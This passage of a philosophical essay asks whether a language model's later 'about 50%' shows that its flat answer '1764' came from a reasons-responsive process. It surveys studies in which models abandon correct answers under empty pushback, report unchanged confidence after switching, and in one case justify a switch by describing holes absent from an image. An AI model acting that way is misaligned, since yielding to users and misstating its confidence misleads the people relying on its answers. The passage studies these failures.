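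Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the adviser's answer was blank, although the researchers had set the difficulty so that about a quarter of first answers would be wrong. Seeing its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer. This matters for the treaty case because the unhedged "1764" is still visible when the user asks how sure the model is.

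To find out whether the model overreacted to disagreement, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks a. Its confidence in b should become

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

If the adviser had picked b, confidence should have risen to about 0.90. An ideal reasoner would therefore lose 17 percentage points after disagreement but gain only 10 after agreement, so a larger fall than rise doesn't by itself show oversensitivity. The comparison with Bayes' rule accounts for this, and the model still gave opposing advice far too much weight relative to supporting advice. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, showed the same two biases.

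The researchers measured confidence using the probabilities the model gave to the two options, so these results describe its internal confidence. The model never expressed doubt in words. The objections it received also came with an accuracy figure, which real users don't provide.

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested something closer to ordinary pushback. Five Gemini models judged whether code met each of its requirements and reported their confidence, then received a complaint that identified no failing case. Over 10,323 checks, confidence fell by roughly the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement, though in the strongest models it fell further when the code did meet it. The models reversed 12.2% of their verdicts on requirements that the code met.

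An equal fall in confidence might be reasonable for someone who knew only that a user was unhappy, but these models had the code and could have checked it again. Their response to the complaint was closer to a blanket hedge than to a correction. The treaty model's "about 50%" could also be a blanket hedge.

### Comparing sound objections with empty ones

A tester can separate correction from yielding by raising two kinds of objection. A sound objection gives a good reason to doubt the answer, and an empty one expresses the same doubt with no reason or a bad one. If a model revises its answer after 80% of sound objections and 70% of empty ones, only the 10-point difference could reflect the quality of the objections. That difference might still have another cause if the sound objections were longer or more specific, so the two kinds should match in length, tone and detail.

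Bui ran an experiment with this structure, using reports and calculations from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. For each of the five models, 15 acceptable drafts received a mistaken objection and five flawed drafts received a valid correction. In some conditions the model kept a private record of its main claims, the evidence for each and the probability that each was right, along with rules for when to revise.

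| | Flawed drafts fixed after a valid correction | Good drafts broken after a mistaken objection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 96.0% | 54.7% | 41 points |
| Record written after reading the objection | 96.0% | 45.3% | 51 points |
| Record written before reading it | 92.0% | 12.0% | 80 points |

Without a record, the models distinguished valid from mistaken objections, but they still ruined more than half of the good drafts. The same record helped much less when the model wrote it after reading the objection, and Bui concludes that by then the model rationalises the critic's view. A record written beforehand but without probabilities gave a gap of only 49 points, though that version also used a different rule for revising.

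The models differed widely, which the pooled figures don't show. With no record, Gemini 3.5 Flash broke all 15 of its good drafts, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke four, and Gemini 4.0 Argon broke none. So language models don't inevitably yield to an empty objection. But Argon still reversed about 10% of its correct verdicts in the code review, so its firmness depended on the task.

A second comparison used 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Half the objections challenged a right answer and half identified a real error. All of them came with a concrete hint, which makes the two kinds easier to compare. Bui reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers fixed. The invented model, which fixes 80% of its wrong answers and abandons 70% of its right ones, would score 55%. Doubling that score and subtracting 100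 gives the gap between the rates of good and bad revisions, here 10 points. The actual gaps ranged from 14 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 43 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In the published scores, the strongest prompt telling models to be stubborn raised balanced accuracy in all four models tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 71.6% to 79.0%, the same score it got with the full record. Bui argues that such prompts only trade one kind of error for the other, but these gains suggest that some of the yielding came from excess deference in models that could already tell good hints from bad ones.

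Models can also use a reasoned critique to improve their answers. Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, had two reasoning models debate 10,112 questions about cause and effect. If the second model disagreed with the first one's answer, it explained why, and the first could then defend or revise its answer. Debate raised accuracy from 78.0% to 87.5% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3. Qwen3's improvement is some evidence that it did not yield blindly, because its partner was the weaker model. If Qwen3 had simply adopted the answers its partner would have given alone, its accuracy should have fallen towards 78%. However, the critic had also read Qwen3's reasoning before responding, and an experiment with deliberately empty critiques would test for blind yielding more directly.

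### New answers with the old confidence

A model can revise its answer without revising its confidence. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about computer-generated images, such as whether a stack of blocks would tip over. The program that draws each image also computes the answer, so the researchers could tell whether each revision was an improvement.

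In one experiment, a user contradicted the model's answer, sometimes with a reason, or just asked whether it was sure. The contradiction was true only when the model had been wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned 6% of its right answers and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, abandoned 73%, after subtracting the changes that occurred when the user merely asked for a final answer. Grok 4.6 abandoned only slightly more than Gemini, 11%, but accepted 28% of true corrections, compared with Gemini's 15%. Jawaid and colleagues warn against comparing a model's rate of bad revisions with its rate of good ones, since the two rates are measured on different questions. The experiment therefore can't be used to compare how a model responds to sound and empty objections.

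The evidence about confidence comes from a separate experiment. Each model gave an answer, a short justification and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then saw the answers of three "peers". In one condition the peers were invented and unanimously contradicted the model, giving the correct answer if the model had been wrong and an incorrect answer if it had been right. The table shows how seven of the ten models responded. The two middle columns again exclude changes that occurred without any peer answers.

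| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61% | 84% | 0.92, 0.95 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 52% | 90% | 0.87, 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 95% | 0.68, 0.67 |
| Inkling | 40% | 72% | 0.93, 0.88 |
| Grok 4.6 | 16% | 78% | 0.82, 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 82% | 0.75, 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 79% | 0.95, 0.96 |

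The models' answers changed a great deal, but their confidence hardly did. Across the ten models and three conditions, the largest change in average confidence was 0.079, and 24 of the 30 changes were smaller than 0.03.

Steady confidence isn't always a mistake, since a model that adopts an answer because three peers agree on it may have grounds for confidence in the new answer. Average confidence can also stay steady because individual rises and falls cancel out. Still, users couldn't tell from the reported confidence that the model had just changed its answer. In an example from the paper, two models saw the same false consensus. One gave up the right answer and the other kept it, and both reported 0.99 confidence before and after. The model that switched justified its new answer by describing three holes that weren't in the image.

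A revision of this kind replaces "1764" with "1781" but states both without hedging. Because the expressed confidence doesn't change, the revision doesn't count as an in-context correction here. The result may not hold for models that reason at length, since the researchers turned reasoning off or set it low wherever they could.

### Instructions to reconsider

Jawaid and colleagues also asked each model for its final answer a second time without showing it any peer answers. The models fixed between 0.3% and 5.9% of their wrong answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 12.8% of its right ones. Average confidence changed by at most 0.012.

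The same request worked better for some models on the short-answer questions. The published rates imply that Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed about 22% of its wrong answers there and abandoned about 2% of its right ones. Part of that improvement may be an artefact of the scoring, which counted a first answer as wrong if the response was cut off or unreadable.

More detailed instructions have a clearer effect on confidence. Bui had models draft an answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, list the claims the answer depended on, give each a probability and recheck the weakest. The gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank by 11 to 21 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points.

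The method reduces overconfidence partly by arithmetic. The model is instructed to multiply the probabilities of its claims, so three claims at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80 give a final confidence of 48%. The result is also capped at 80% if any claim is doubtful. Because these models were usually wrong on the exam, almost anything that lowered their confidence on every answer would have helped. The Brier error, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), fell in every model, but only to between 0.34 and 0.49, which is still worse than the 0.25 a model would score by answering "50%" every time.

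Models can correct their overconfidence better when someone gives them evidence about their past performance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, stored a model's earlier tasks with its stated confidence, the graded result and a short lesson the model had written afterwards. For each new task, the model saw some similar cases, named any recurring mistake and restated its confidence. A model that had claimed 90% confidence on similar tasks but succeeded on 60% of them could take that gap into account.

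In 23 of 24 comparisons, the final estimate separated right from wrong answers at least as well as ten repeated samples did, and with much lower calibration error. Half of the estimate was the model's past success rate on 50 similar tasks, calculated outside the model, so the result doesn't isolate what reflection contributed. The method also requires someone to have graded the earlier work. The result shows that outside evidence can help correct a model's stated confidence, but the treaty model doesn't have such evidence.

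Asking a model how confident it is can also have an unwelcome side effect. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used up to four rounds of false arguments to try to persuade six models to abandon correct yes-or-no answers. After each round they asked the question again separately, so that merely going along with an argument in the conversation wouldn't count as a changed belief. They then repeated the experiment while asking the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5.

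People who reflect on their attitudes often become harder to persuade, but the models became easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini's resistance on general factual questions barely changed under ordinary persuasion, but fell by 42 percentage points when the false argument came with a claim of authority. Resistance often rose for Mistral 7B. It also rose for Llama 3.2 3B, which had little room to get worse because it had been giving in almost every time.

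In this experiment, a model's confidence declined round by round before it gave in, but the decline tracked the progress of a false argument rather than any real weakness in the original answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence level may amplify doubts that would otherwise stay hidden, or that the stated number has little connection to whatever keeps an answer stable. They tested mostly small models and no frontier models, so the effect may be weaker in current systems. It is still a reason for caution about the treaty exchange, because the question that elicits "about 50%" could also make the model more likely to accept 1781 from a user who is wrong.

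### Reflection the model begins itself

A model may be able to recognise a mistake and still fail to look for it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot", in which models correct an error presented as someone else's work but miss the same error in their own output until something cues them to look again. The finding is about errors, not confidence, but it fits the latitude experiment, in which seeing its own answer made Gemma surer of it. A tester could look for the same pattern in the treaty case by presenting "1764" as another person's answer and asking the model how likely it is to be right.

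Reasoning models are the natural place to look for unrequested checks, because their training encourages them to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built from the same four base models. On six datasets, every model had to reason about the question, assess its confidence and choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

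The size of the improvement depends on the measure. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, average calibration error fell from 0.129 to 0.042 for R1-Distill, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5. Its AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782, so most of the improvement came from sounding less sure overall. The reasoning version of GLM-4 improved more at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.675 to 0.777 and accuracy almost unchanged.

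Qwen3 would give the most direct comparison, because a user can switch its reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.650 without reasoning, and Yoon and colleagues report 0.807 with it. But their tables list exactly the same figures for Qwen3 with reasoning as for QwQ, a separate model. This looks like a copying error, so it is safer to rely on the other models.

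How the models reasoned is more relevant to the ownership question than how much their scores improved. In one example, R1-Distill settled on Cleisthenes as its answer. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out. Its confidence changed for a reason while its answer stayed the same, the reverse of what happened with the three peers. Across the datasets, calibration improved gradually as the reasoning went on, and it got worse when the researchers removed passages where the model explored alternatives or backtracked.

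Some evidence also counts against treating longer reasoning as a general remedy. Three of the six reasoning models rarely assessed their own confidence even though the prompt told them to, and the researchers had to force that step. Explicit reasoning about confidence then added little, so the benefit seems to have come from testing the answer rather than from reflecting on confidence. In three comparisons, the ordinary model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the reasoning model's did. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to multiple-choice questions, where a model could lower its confidence on finding that its own answer wasn't among the options. They regard the advantage as unearned, but not finding its answer among the options is a good reason for a model to be less confident.

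Newer, more capable models are also overconfident on hard questions. Gemini 4.0 Argon answered 45.6% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly. Without Bui's rechecking procedure, its Brier error was 0.44, close to the 0.54 it would have received if it had given every answer 100% confidence.

Even the favourable results fall short of unaided correction. The models generated the doubts themselves, but Yoon and colleagues asked every model to report its confidence. The closest result to an unprompted effect comes from Tao and colleagues, who found that GPT-5's ordinary wording improved when it had room to reason, with no instruction to hedge.

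Of the three triggers, reasoning that a model starts on its own therefore seems most likely to produce real recalibration, though only in some models and often only partly. Bare challenges mostly produce a new answer or a general loss of confidence. A reasoned objection can lead a capable model to a better answer, but the experiments don't show that its stated confidence improves too. Instructions to reconsider make models sound less sure more reliably than they make them doubt the answers that are wrong, unless someone also supplies graded evidence of past mistakes. If a user asks a model how sure it is and it answers "about 50%", it might be reporting real doubt or going along with the doubt the question suggested, and the reply alone isn't enough to tell which.

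## Deciding whether the same process produces the default and the correction

Even if the treaty model's "about 50%" reflects real doubt, it might not be evidence of how the model produced the flat "1764". The argument's second premise is that the ability to correct shows that the process behind the default is responsive to reasons. That follows only if the same process produces both the default and the correction.

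For example, a man who is half asleep answers his phone and says the meeting is at nine. Ten minutes later, when he is awake, he says he isn't certain. His second answer shows that he can assess his memory when awake, but not that whatever produced the first answer was assessing anything.

Fischer and Ravizza build this restriction into their theory. *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility* (Cyr and Tognazzini, 2024) sets out their definitions, on which we judge a mechanism by how the agent would respond to other reasons in situations where "the same kind of mechanism is operative". A tester therefore holds the mechanism fixed and varies the reasons. In the story about Frank Zappa, if the demon had stepped in and forced Frank to keep playing, we would have learned nothing from that about how he played without the demon's control.

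Fischer and Ravizza include this restriction because they apply the test to the mechanism rather than the agent, who, like Frank, may have been unable to do otherwise. They therefore need a way to tell whether two actions come from the same mechanism.

### How to tell mechanisms apart

Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for choosing which mechanism to assess. They presuppose that "for each act, there is an intuitively natural mechanism" (quoted in Taylor 2016, *Remixed Responsibility*, a thesis defending a modified version of their theory). Relying on intuition works fairly well for people, because we have a lifetime's practice in distinguishing deliberation from reflexes and sleepwalking, but nobody has comparable practice with language models.

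The philosopher Carl Ginet suggested dropping mechanisms altogether. His paper *Working with Fischer and Ravizza's Account of Moral Responsibility* (2006) revises the theory for people who think we are responsible only for what we could have avoided. He proposes asking whether the *agent*, at the time of the action, would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons to do otherwise. The demon doesn't change the answer, because we consider the agent "as he actually was" and ignore how the demon's intervention would have changed him. Frank, as he actually was, would have switched to guitar for Hendrix.

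Fischer calls this a subtle suggestion but doubts that it avoids the difficulty. To separate what was true of the agent at the time from what would have been true of him in other situations, we have to decide which of his features to hold fixed. Fischer notes that similar puzzles arise for physical properties such as solubility. A sugar cube seems soluble even if its owner would seal it in plastic whenever it came near water, because we consider the cube as it is, without the plastic. We know which features of the sugar to hold fixed, but when a model has just written "1764", we don't know whether "the model as it actually was" means its weights, its weights together with the conversation, or the state of its internal activations at that moment.

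Michael McKenna raised a different problem in a 2001 review of Fischer and Ravizza's book. According to Taylor, he argued that if we define a mechanism by its fine neurological detail, we can't plausibly hold it fixed. Thinking about a new reason changes what happens in the brain, so by that definition every new reason would bring a new mechanism.

Taylor replies that responsiveness to reasons is a large-scale property, which nobody could identify by listing micro-level facts about neurons. That seems right, but it only rules out defining a process by such micro-level facts. We still have to choose among the larger-scale descriptions of the process.

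### Three ways of drawing the line in the treaty case

#### The weights alone

A model's weights are the same before and after the user asks "how sure are you?" If the mechanism is defined as the weights, the default and the correction always come from the same mechanism, and every correction counts as evidence about the default.

The philosopher Yishai Cohen proposed that whether a mechanism is responsive to reasons depends only on the agent's intrinsic properties. Cyr and Tognazzini find this plausible at first sight, since a person's capacities don't seem to depend on anything happening across town, but they point out that Cohen's example gives it little support. Being a mile from a post office is clearly irrelevant to how someone makes decisions, but it doesn't follow that every external fact is irrelevant. Cohen's principle would support this view if a prompt stayed outside the model,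 because the prompt then couldn't affect whether the model's mechanism is responsive. But processing the prompt changes the model's activations, which are as internal as its weights.

The larger problem with treating the weights as the mechanism is that almost any capable model's default would count as responsive to reasons, however the model behaved when nobody gave it a role. With suitable instructions, the same weights can generate the answers of a meticulous archivist or of a quiz host who never admits a doubt. If the weights are the mechanism, the archivist's "possibly 1764" shows that the default is responsive to reasons, even if the user had to write three pages of instructions to get that answer.

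The same objection applies to R. Jay Wallace's view that human responsibility depends on an agent's general powers of reflective self-control and not on the particular mechanism at work. Taylor, drawing on Fischer, objects that a person under hypnosis still has those powers, although they aren't operating. Someone who identifies the mechanism with the weights makes a similar mistake by crediting the default with abilities that may not have been operating when the model produced it.

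#### The weights plus the whole context

At the other extreme, the mechanism could be defined as the weights together with every word in the conversation. Adding "how sure are you?" to the question about the treaty would then change the mechanism, so no correction would come from the same mechanism as the default.

This view makes the test impossible to pass. A new reason usually reaches a model as text, so any new reason would create a new mechanism, and no mechanism could respond to a reason it didn't already contain. This is McKenna's problem about neurons, with words in place of neurons. People would also fail the test, because hearing Hendrix's request changes what is going on in Frank's head.

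A more sensible version would hold fixed the text that sets up how the model works, such as a system prompt saying "You are a cautious archivist," and vary the text that supplies considerations, such as "Another source dates the treaty to 1781." But the question "How sure are you?" does some of both. It indicates that the user cares about reliability, which is a reason to mention doubt, and it also changes the model's task from producing an answer to judging one.

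#### The process that turns confidence into wording

The model's overconfidence is a disposition to state doubtful answers flatly, so the most relevant mechanism is the one that leads from its internal confidence to its choice of words. This fits Fischer and Ravizza's idea that the mechanism is the process that actually produces the conduct. It also makes the question empirical, because researchers can investigate what happens inside the model when it gives the default answer and when it corrects it.

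A single process might produce both answers by adding a hedge when confidence falls below some threshold. The threshold would be very low by default, so the model would give even an answer with an internal confidence of 0.5 without a hedge. The user's question would raise the threshold. We could then learn something about the process behind the default from the correction. Alternatively, the model might word its ordinary answers without using its internal confidence, and the user's question might prompt a separate assessment. "About 50%" would then be like the man's second answer about the meeting.

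The default and the correction might also fall between these two cases, drawing on the same internal confidence but turning it into words through different steps. Finding that the model has one store of confidence information would therefore not show that the same process produces both. For that, they would have to share the step that turns confidence into words.

### Evidence that models use their confidence

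The best evidence for a shared process comes from a study of whether models use their confidence in deciding to answer a question. In Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the researchers describe such a decision in two stages. The model forms some degree of confidence, and a policy then compares this with a threshold. Although the study is about declining to answer, a process that adds hedges could have the same structure. (Kumaran also led the experiment on latitudes described earlier.)

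In the first of the study's four phases, the researchers turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and put 1,000 questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model had to reply with a single number from 1 to 4, and the prompt didn't mention confidence. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and adjusted it using other questions, so that it roughly matched how often the model was right. In a separate exchange, they also showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale.

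In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, not answering. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. When its confidence in the first phase was 0.1 higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline.

That result matters here because confidence measured in one context predicted behaviour in another. It also counts against the suspicion that models just decline certain kinds of question, because the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the availability of related text or features of the question's wording. Still, confidence alone predicted GPT-4o's choices fairly loosely, with a pseudo-*R*² of 0.106, where 0 means that it doesn't help to predict them. The model's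 accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

#### Changing confidence from inside

Such a correlation doesn't show that low confidence causes a model to decline, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues used *activation steering*, adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations while it runs. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favoured an answer over declining and 25 on which it favoured an answer only weakly. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's to get a pattern for high confidence, then reversed it to get one for low confidence.

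They tried these patterns on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of the time. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. This is good evidence that something inside the model controls how readily it answers.

It is less clear that this something is confidence. The researchers estimated that 67.1% of the effect came from a shift of confidence between the answers and the option of declining, and 26.2% from a change in the policy that maps confidence to a decision. But they measured the shift by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, and Gemma gave whichever option was most probable. The measure therefore nearly restates the outcome it is supposed to explain. The researchers also built the steering pattern from the gap between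 these probabilities, so the pattern might represent a willingness to answer rather than a belief that the answer is right.

#### Changing the threshold by instruction

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied that threshold from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted its choices. Confidence and the threshold had almost equal effects (1.09 and 1.03 on a standardised scale).

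This is the pattern we would expect if an instruction changed the threshold and left the underlying confidence unchanged. If hedging works the same way, asking the treaty model how sure it is might make it hedge at a lower level of doubt without bringing in a different process. However, GPT-4o followed the instruction only roughly. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it should almost always have answered, but it declined about half the time.

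The model's confidence also changed between contexts. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the model "substantially recomputes" its probabilities when declining becomes an option. In 18% of cases, GPT-4o no longer favoured the answer it had chosen from the four in the first phase. So the confidence that guided its decisions resembled its earlier confidence but wasn't a copy of it.

#### What the experiment leaves open about wording

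Declining to answer is different from hedging, and the treaty model could use one process to decide whether to answer and another to choose between "1764" and "possibly 1764". More importantly, none of the four phases shows how confidence affects wording when nobody has mentioned uncertainty. The prompts that allowed the models to decline either urged caution or gave them a rule about confidence. The prompt that did neither allowed them to give only a single number, so they couldn't hedge.

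Kumaran and colleagues also say that their two stages describe what the model's decisions accomplish, not which internal components are responsible. This matters less if Taylor is right that mechanisms are large-scale, because two processes might then count as the same mechanism if they perform the same function, even if some internal details differ. But someone would still have to show that the processes behind the model's wording perform the same function, and showing that confidence guides one kind of decision doesn't show that it guides another.

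### Looking for verbal confidence inside the model

The same study contains evidence closer to the treaty case. Kumaran and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a language model's activations. They used Gemma's activations from the first phase, at the last point before it answered, when nobody had asked about confidence.

The probes explained 39% of the variation in the confidence ratings that Gemma gave in the separate exchange, and 58% of the variation in the probabilities of its chosen answers. The activations contained a good deal of information about the ratings that the probabilities didn't, so the ratings didn't simply reproduce the probabilities. Probes trained on activations from the end of the question, before the answer options appeared, explained almost none of the variation.

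Some of the information a model later uses to report its confidence can therefore be present before it answers. If the same holds for the treaty model, part of the doubt in "about 50%" was already there when the model wrote "1764", before it was asked "how sure are you?" That would make the correction more relevant to the default than the man's second answer is to his first, assuming that he had no doubts while half asleep.

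But a probe detects information whether or not the model uses it. The model might have information about its doubt even if the process that words its ordinary answers doesn't use it. The probes also predicted a choice among ten levels of confidence, not whether Gemma would hedge a sentence of its own.

A more direct experiment would look for a pattern of activations that distinguishes hedged sentences from flat ones, then suppress it and see which hedges disappear. Adding the pattern to an ordinary answer would be less informative, because getting "possibly 1764" would show only that researchers can make the model hedge. Models hedge some answers without being asked, including about a quarter of the wrong ones in *Wrong with Confidence*. If suppressing the pattern removed both these spontaneous hedges and the ones users ask for, while leaving the rest of the wording unchanged, the two would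 share an internal component. If only the requested hedges disappeared, the request would be activating something that the default doesn't use.

The experimenters would also need to check whether, under ordinary prompts, the pattern is stronger when the model's answers are less stable. A component might produce hedges both by default and on request, but vary with the model's internal confidence only on request. The default and the correction would then share that component, but this would give little reason to think the default responds to doubt.

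### A question or a drug

Even if the same process produces both answers, a prompt could change its output in a way that has nothing to do with reasons. Suppose a woman confidently states the year of a battle. If a friend asks whether she is sure, and she thinks about it and says "maybe not", she has responded to the question. If a sedative makes her speak tentatively, she is using the same memory and vocabulary, but she hasn't responded to a reason for doubt.

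In a related case, Fischer and Ravizza say that a reasons-responsive mechanism produced by hypnosis "is not, in an important intuitive sense, the agent's own" (quoted in Taylor). They are concerned with ownership, whereas the sedative raises a more basic doubt about whether the change in behaviour is evidence of responsiveness at all.

Activation steering resembles the drug, because the researchers add numbers to the model's activations and give it nothing to understand. Steering can show which internal states affect a decision, but a steered model that declines more often isn't responding to a reason to decline. An instructed threshold is more like a question, because it has a meaning and GPT-4o's behaviour changed broadly in line with that meaning.

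Most prompts probably work partly by getting the model to reconsider its answer and partly by directly changing how certain it sounds. Questions affect people in both ways too. A stern tone of voice can make someone sound less certain before she has considered whether she is right. So testing how far a prompt's effect depends on its meaning is more useful than assigning the prompt to one category or the other.

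#### Paraphrases

If the model responds to what a request means, other ways of making the same request should have much the same effect. In the fourth phase of their study, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's response depended on the wording. The instruction they had used with GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions when the threshold was 100%, where it should answer only if it is completely certain.

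So the effect didn't depend on a single phrase, but the phrasing mattered far more than it would for a person who understood all 20 versions. The researchers chose the paraphrase with the highest rate of declining for their main experiment, which means Gemma's results there show how it responds to an unusually effective instruction. Some of the variation may come from the model misunderstanding the instruction, as people also do when instructions are clumsy. A tester could allow for this by having the model explain each paraphrase before counting a failure against it.

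For the treaty model, a tester could replace "how sure are you?" with "what are the chances that's right?" or "would you bet on that date?", and ask the same question in another language. The tester should compare which answers the model softens, not just how many, because two phrasings could each lead it to soften 40% of its answers, but different ones.

#### Irrelevant text

The opposite check changes the prompt in a way that gives the model no reason to change its confidence. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed passages from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics problems. In one test, they took partial solutions that Qwen3-32B had written without the extra text, removed the last 64 tokens from each and asked the model how confident it was in them. The model gave the top confidence score 62.0% of the time with no added text and 90.4% of the time after about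 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

The added text also made the model less likely to check its work. When Rodionov and colleagues had it continue from nearly finished reasoning, it ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 46% of the time, compared with 21% without the text. "Maybe" appeared in 9% of the continuations instead of 23%. When the model mentioned the Shakespeare at all, it briefly dismissed it as irrelevant. The text therefore seems to have affected the model without being treated as a consideration, so its effect looks more like that of the sedative than that of the question.

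The irrelevant text made the model more confident, which suggests that an unhedged answer late in a long conversation may be partly due to the conversation's length. It doesn't suggest that any odd prompt will produce hedging. The experiment concerned confidence in partial solutions to mathematics problems, and Rodionov and colleagues don't explain the internal cause, so the same effect may not occur with short factual answers.

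In the treaty case, after the model writes "1764", the tester can ask an irrelevant question about as long as "how sure are you?", such as what 1764 is in Roman numerals, and then ask the model to restate its answer about the treaty. If the model says "possibly 1764" as often as it does after the question about confidence, a second turn is enough to soften the answer, and the question's meaning has little to do with it. If only questions about confidence soften the answer, and they do so however they are worded, the model is responding to what they mean.

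Such a model might still be correcting itself only because the question prompts it to. A witness who starts saying "I think" because her lawyer told her to has understood the lawyer, but she may not have noticed any reason to doubt her memory.

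## Deciding whether the default is responsive to reasons

The treaty model could answer "how sure are you?" well even if its doubt had no influence on its first answer. So even if a single process produces both the unqualified "1764" and the later "about 50%", the second premise also requires that process to respond to reasons, above all to the model's own doubt. Philosophers disagree about how much responsiveness is enough, and about whether an ability that appears only with someone else's help counts.

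### Moderate reasons-responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza's test uses two abilities. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons for acting otherwise, and *reactivity* is the ability to act on those reasons. *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza 2012, first published in their 1998 book) sets a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity.

A moderately responsive mechanism is *regularly receptive*. If we hold the mechanism fixed and vary the situation, the agent would recognise a range of reasons, some of them moral. Those reasons would form a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows the agent's values and beliefs. The mechanism need only be *weakly reactive*, which means that in at least one possible situation the agent would have a sufficient reason to do otherwise and would act on it.

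A model might treat an internal confidence of 0.5 as a reason to hedge but not treat 0.3 as one. Each response might look sensible alone, but together they form no understandable pattern, because any reason to hedge at 0.5 is stronger at 0.3. The requirement that some reasons be moral excludes agents such as clever animals, which may respond well to rewards and threats but not to the thought that they are wronging someone.

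The two standards differ because many blameworthy people see the reasons against what they're doing but don't act on them. Imagine an accountant who pads his expenses every month, knows he shouldn't, and would stop for almost nothing except an auditor in the room. If responsibility required regular reactivity, his persistence would excuse him. Fischer and Ravizza hold that if his mechanism can react to the auditor, it can react to any reason to stop. They don't hold the same about receptivity, since someone can see that an auditor is a reason to stop without seeing that the padding is unfair to his colleagues.

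Alfred Mele's main objection concerns a man with agoraphobia who hasn't left his house for years. He misses his daughter's wedding although he sees excellent reasons to go. He would run outside if the house were on fire, so he is weakly reactive, and the theory seems to imply that he is responsible for missing the wedding. A defender can reply that terror of the fire would trigger a different mechanism, but this again raises the difficulty of telling mechanisms apart. Otherwise, the defender has to claim that if the man can respond to a fire, he can also respond to a wedding. That kind of inference isn't plausible for phobias, and it is no more plausible for a model that hedges only after a page of instructions.

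Weak reactivity is the half of the test that is very easy for the treaty model to pass. If the default and the correction share a process, one reply of "about 50%" that comes from real doubt is enough to show it. Receptivity is much harder to establish because it concerns a whole pattern of reasons.

### What "how sure are you?" adds

When the model writes "1764", its internal confidence is already 0.5. This is the reason to hedge, and it is equally good before and after the user asks "How sure are you?" That question contains no evidence about the treaty, unlike an objection such as "I thought it was 1781", so it must work by changing something other than the evidence.

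The user's question might give the model a reason to *mention* its doubt. In *On fundamental responsibility*, Malmgren (2019) distinguishes deliberation about what to believe, where only considerations bearing on truth can support an answer, from deliberation about what to do, where desirability and consequences also count. The question is irrelevant to what the model should believe about the treaty, but it indicates that the user cares about reliability, which is relevant to what the model should say.

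If the model had no reason to mention its doubt until the person asked how sure it was, its unqualified answer wasn't a failure. That might be true in a rapid quiz where both sides expect guesses. But ordinarily, a person who asks for the date of an event has an interest in not mistaking a guess for a fact, whether or not they say so. Asking how sure the model is makes that interest explicit and probably strengthens the model's reason to mention its doubt, but the reason was already there.

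#### Attention, permission or instruction

Asking the model how confident it is might draw its attention to doubt it already had. On this reading, information about the doubt was available when the model wrote "1764", but it didn't affect the choice of words. The default would then involve a failure of receptivity, because nothing in the process that chose the words treated the doubt as a reason to hedge.

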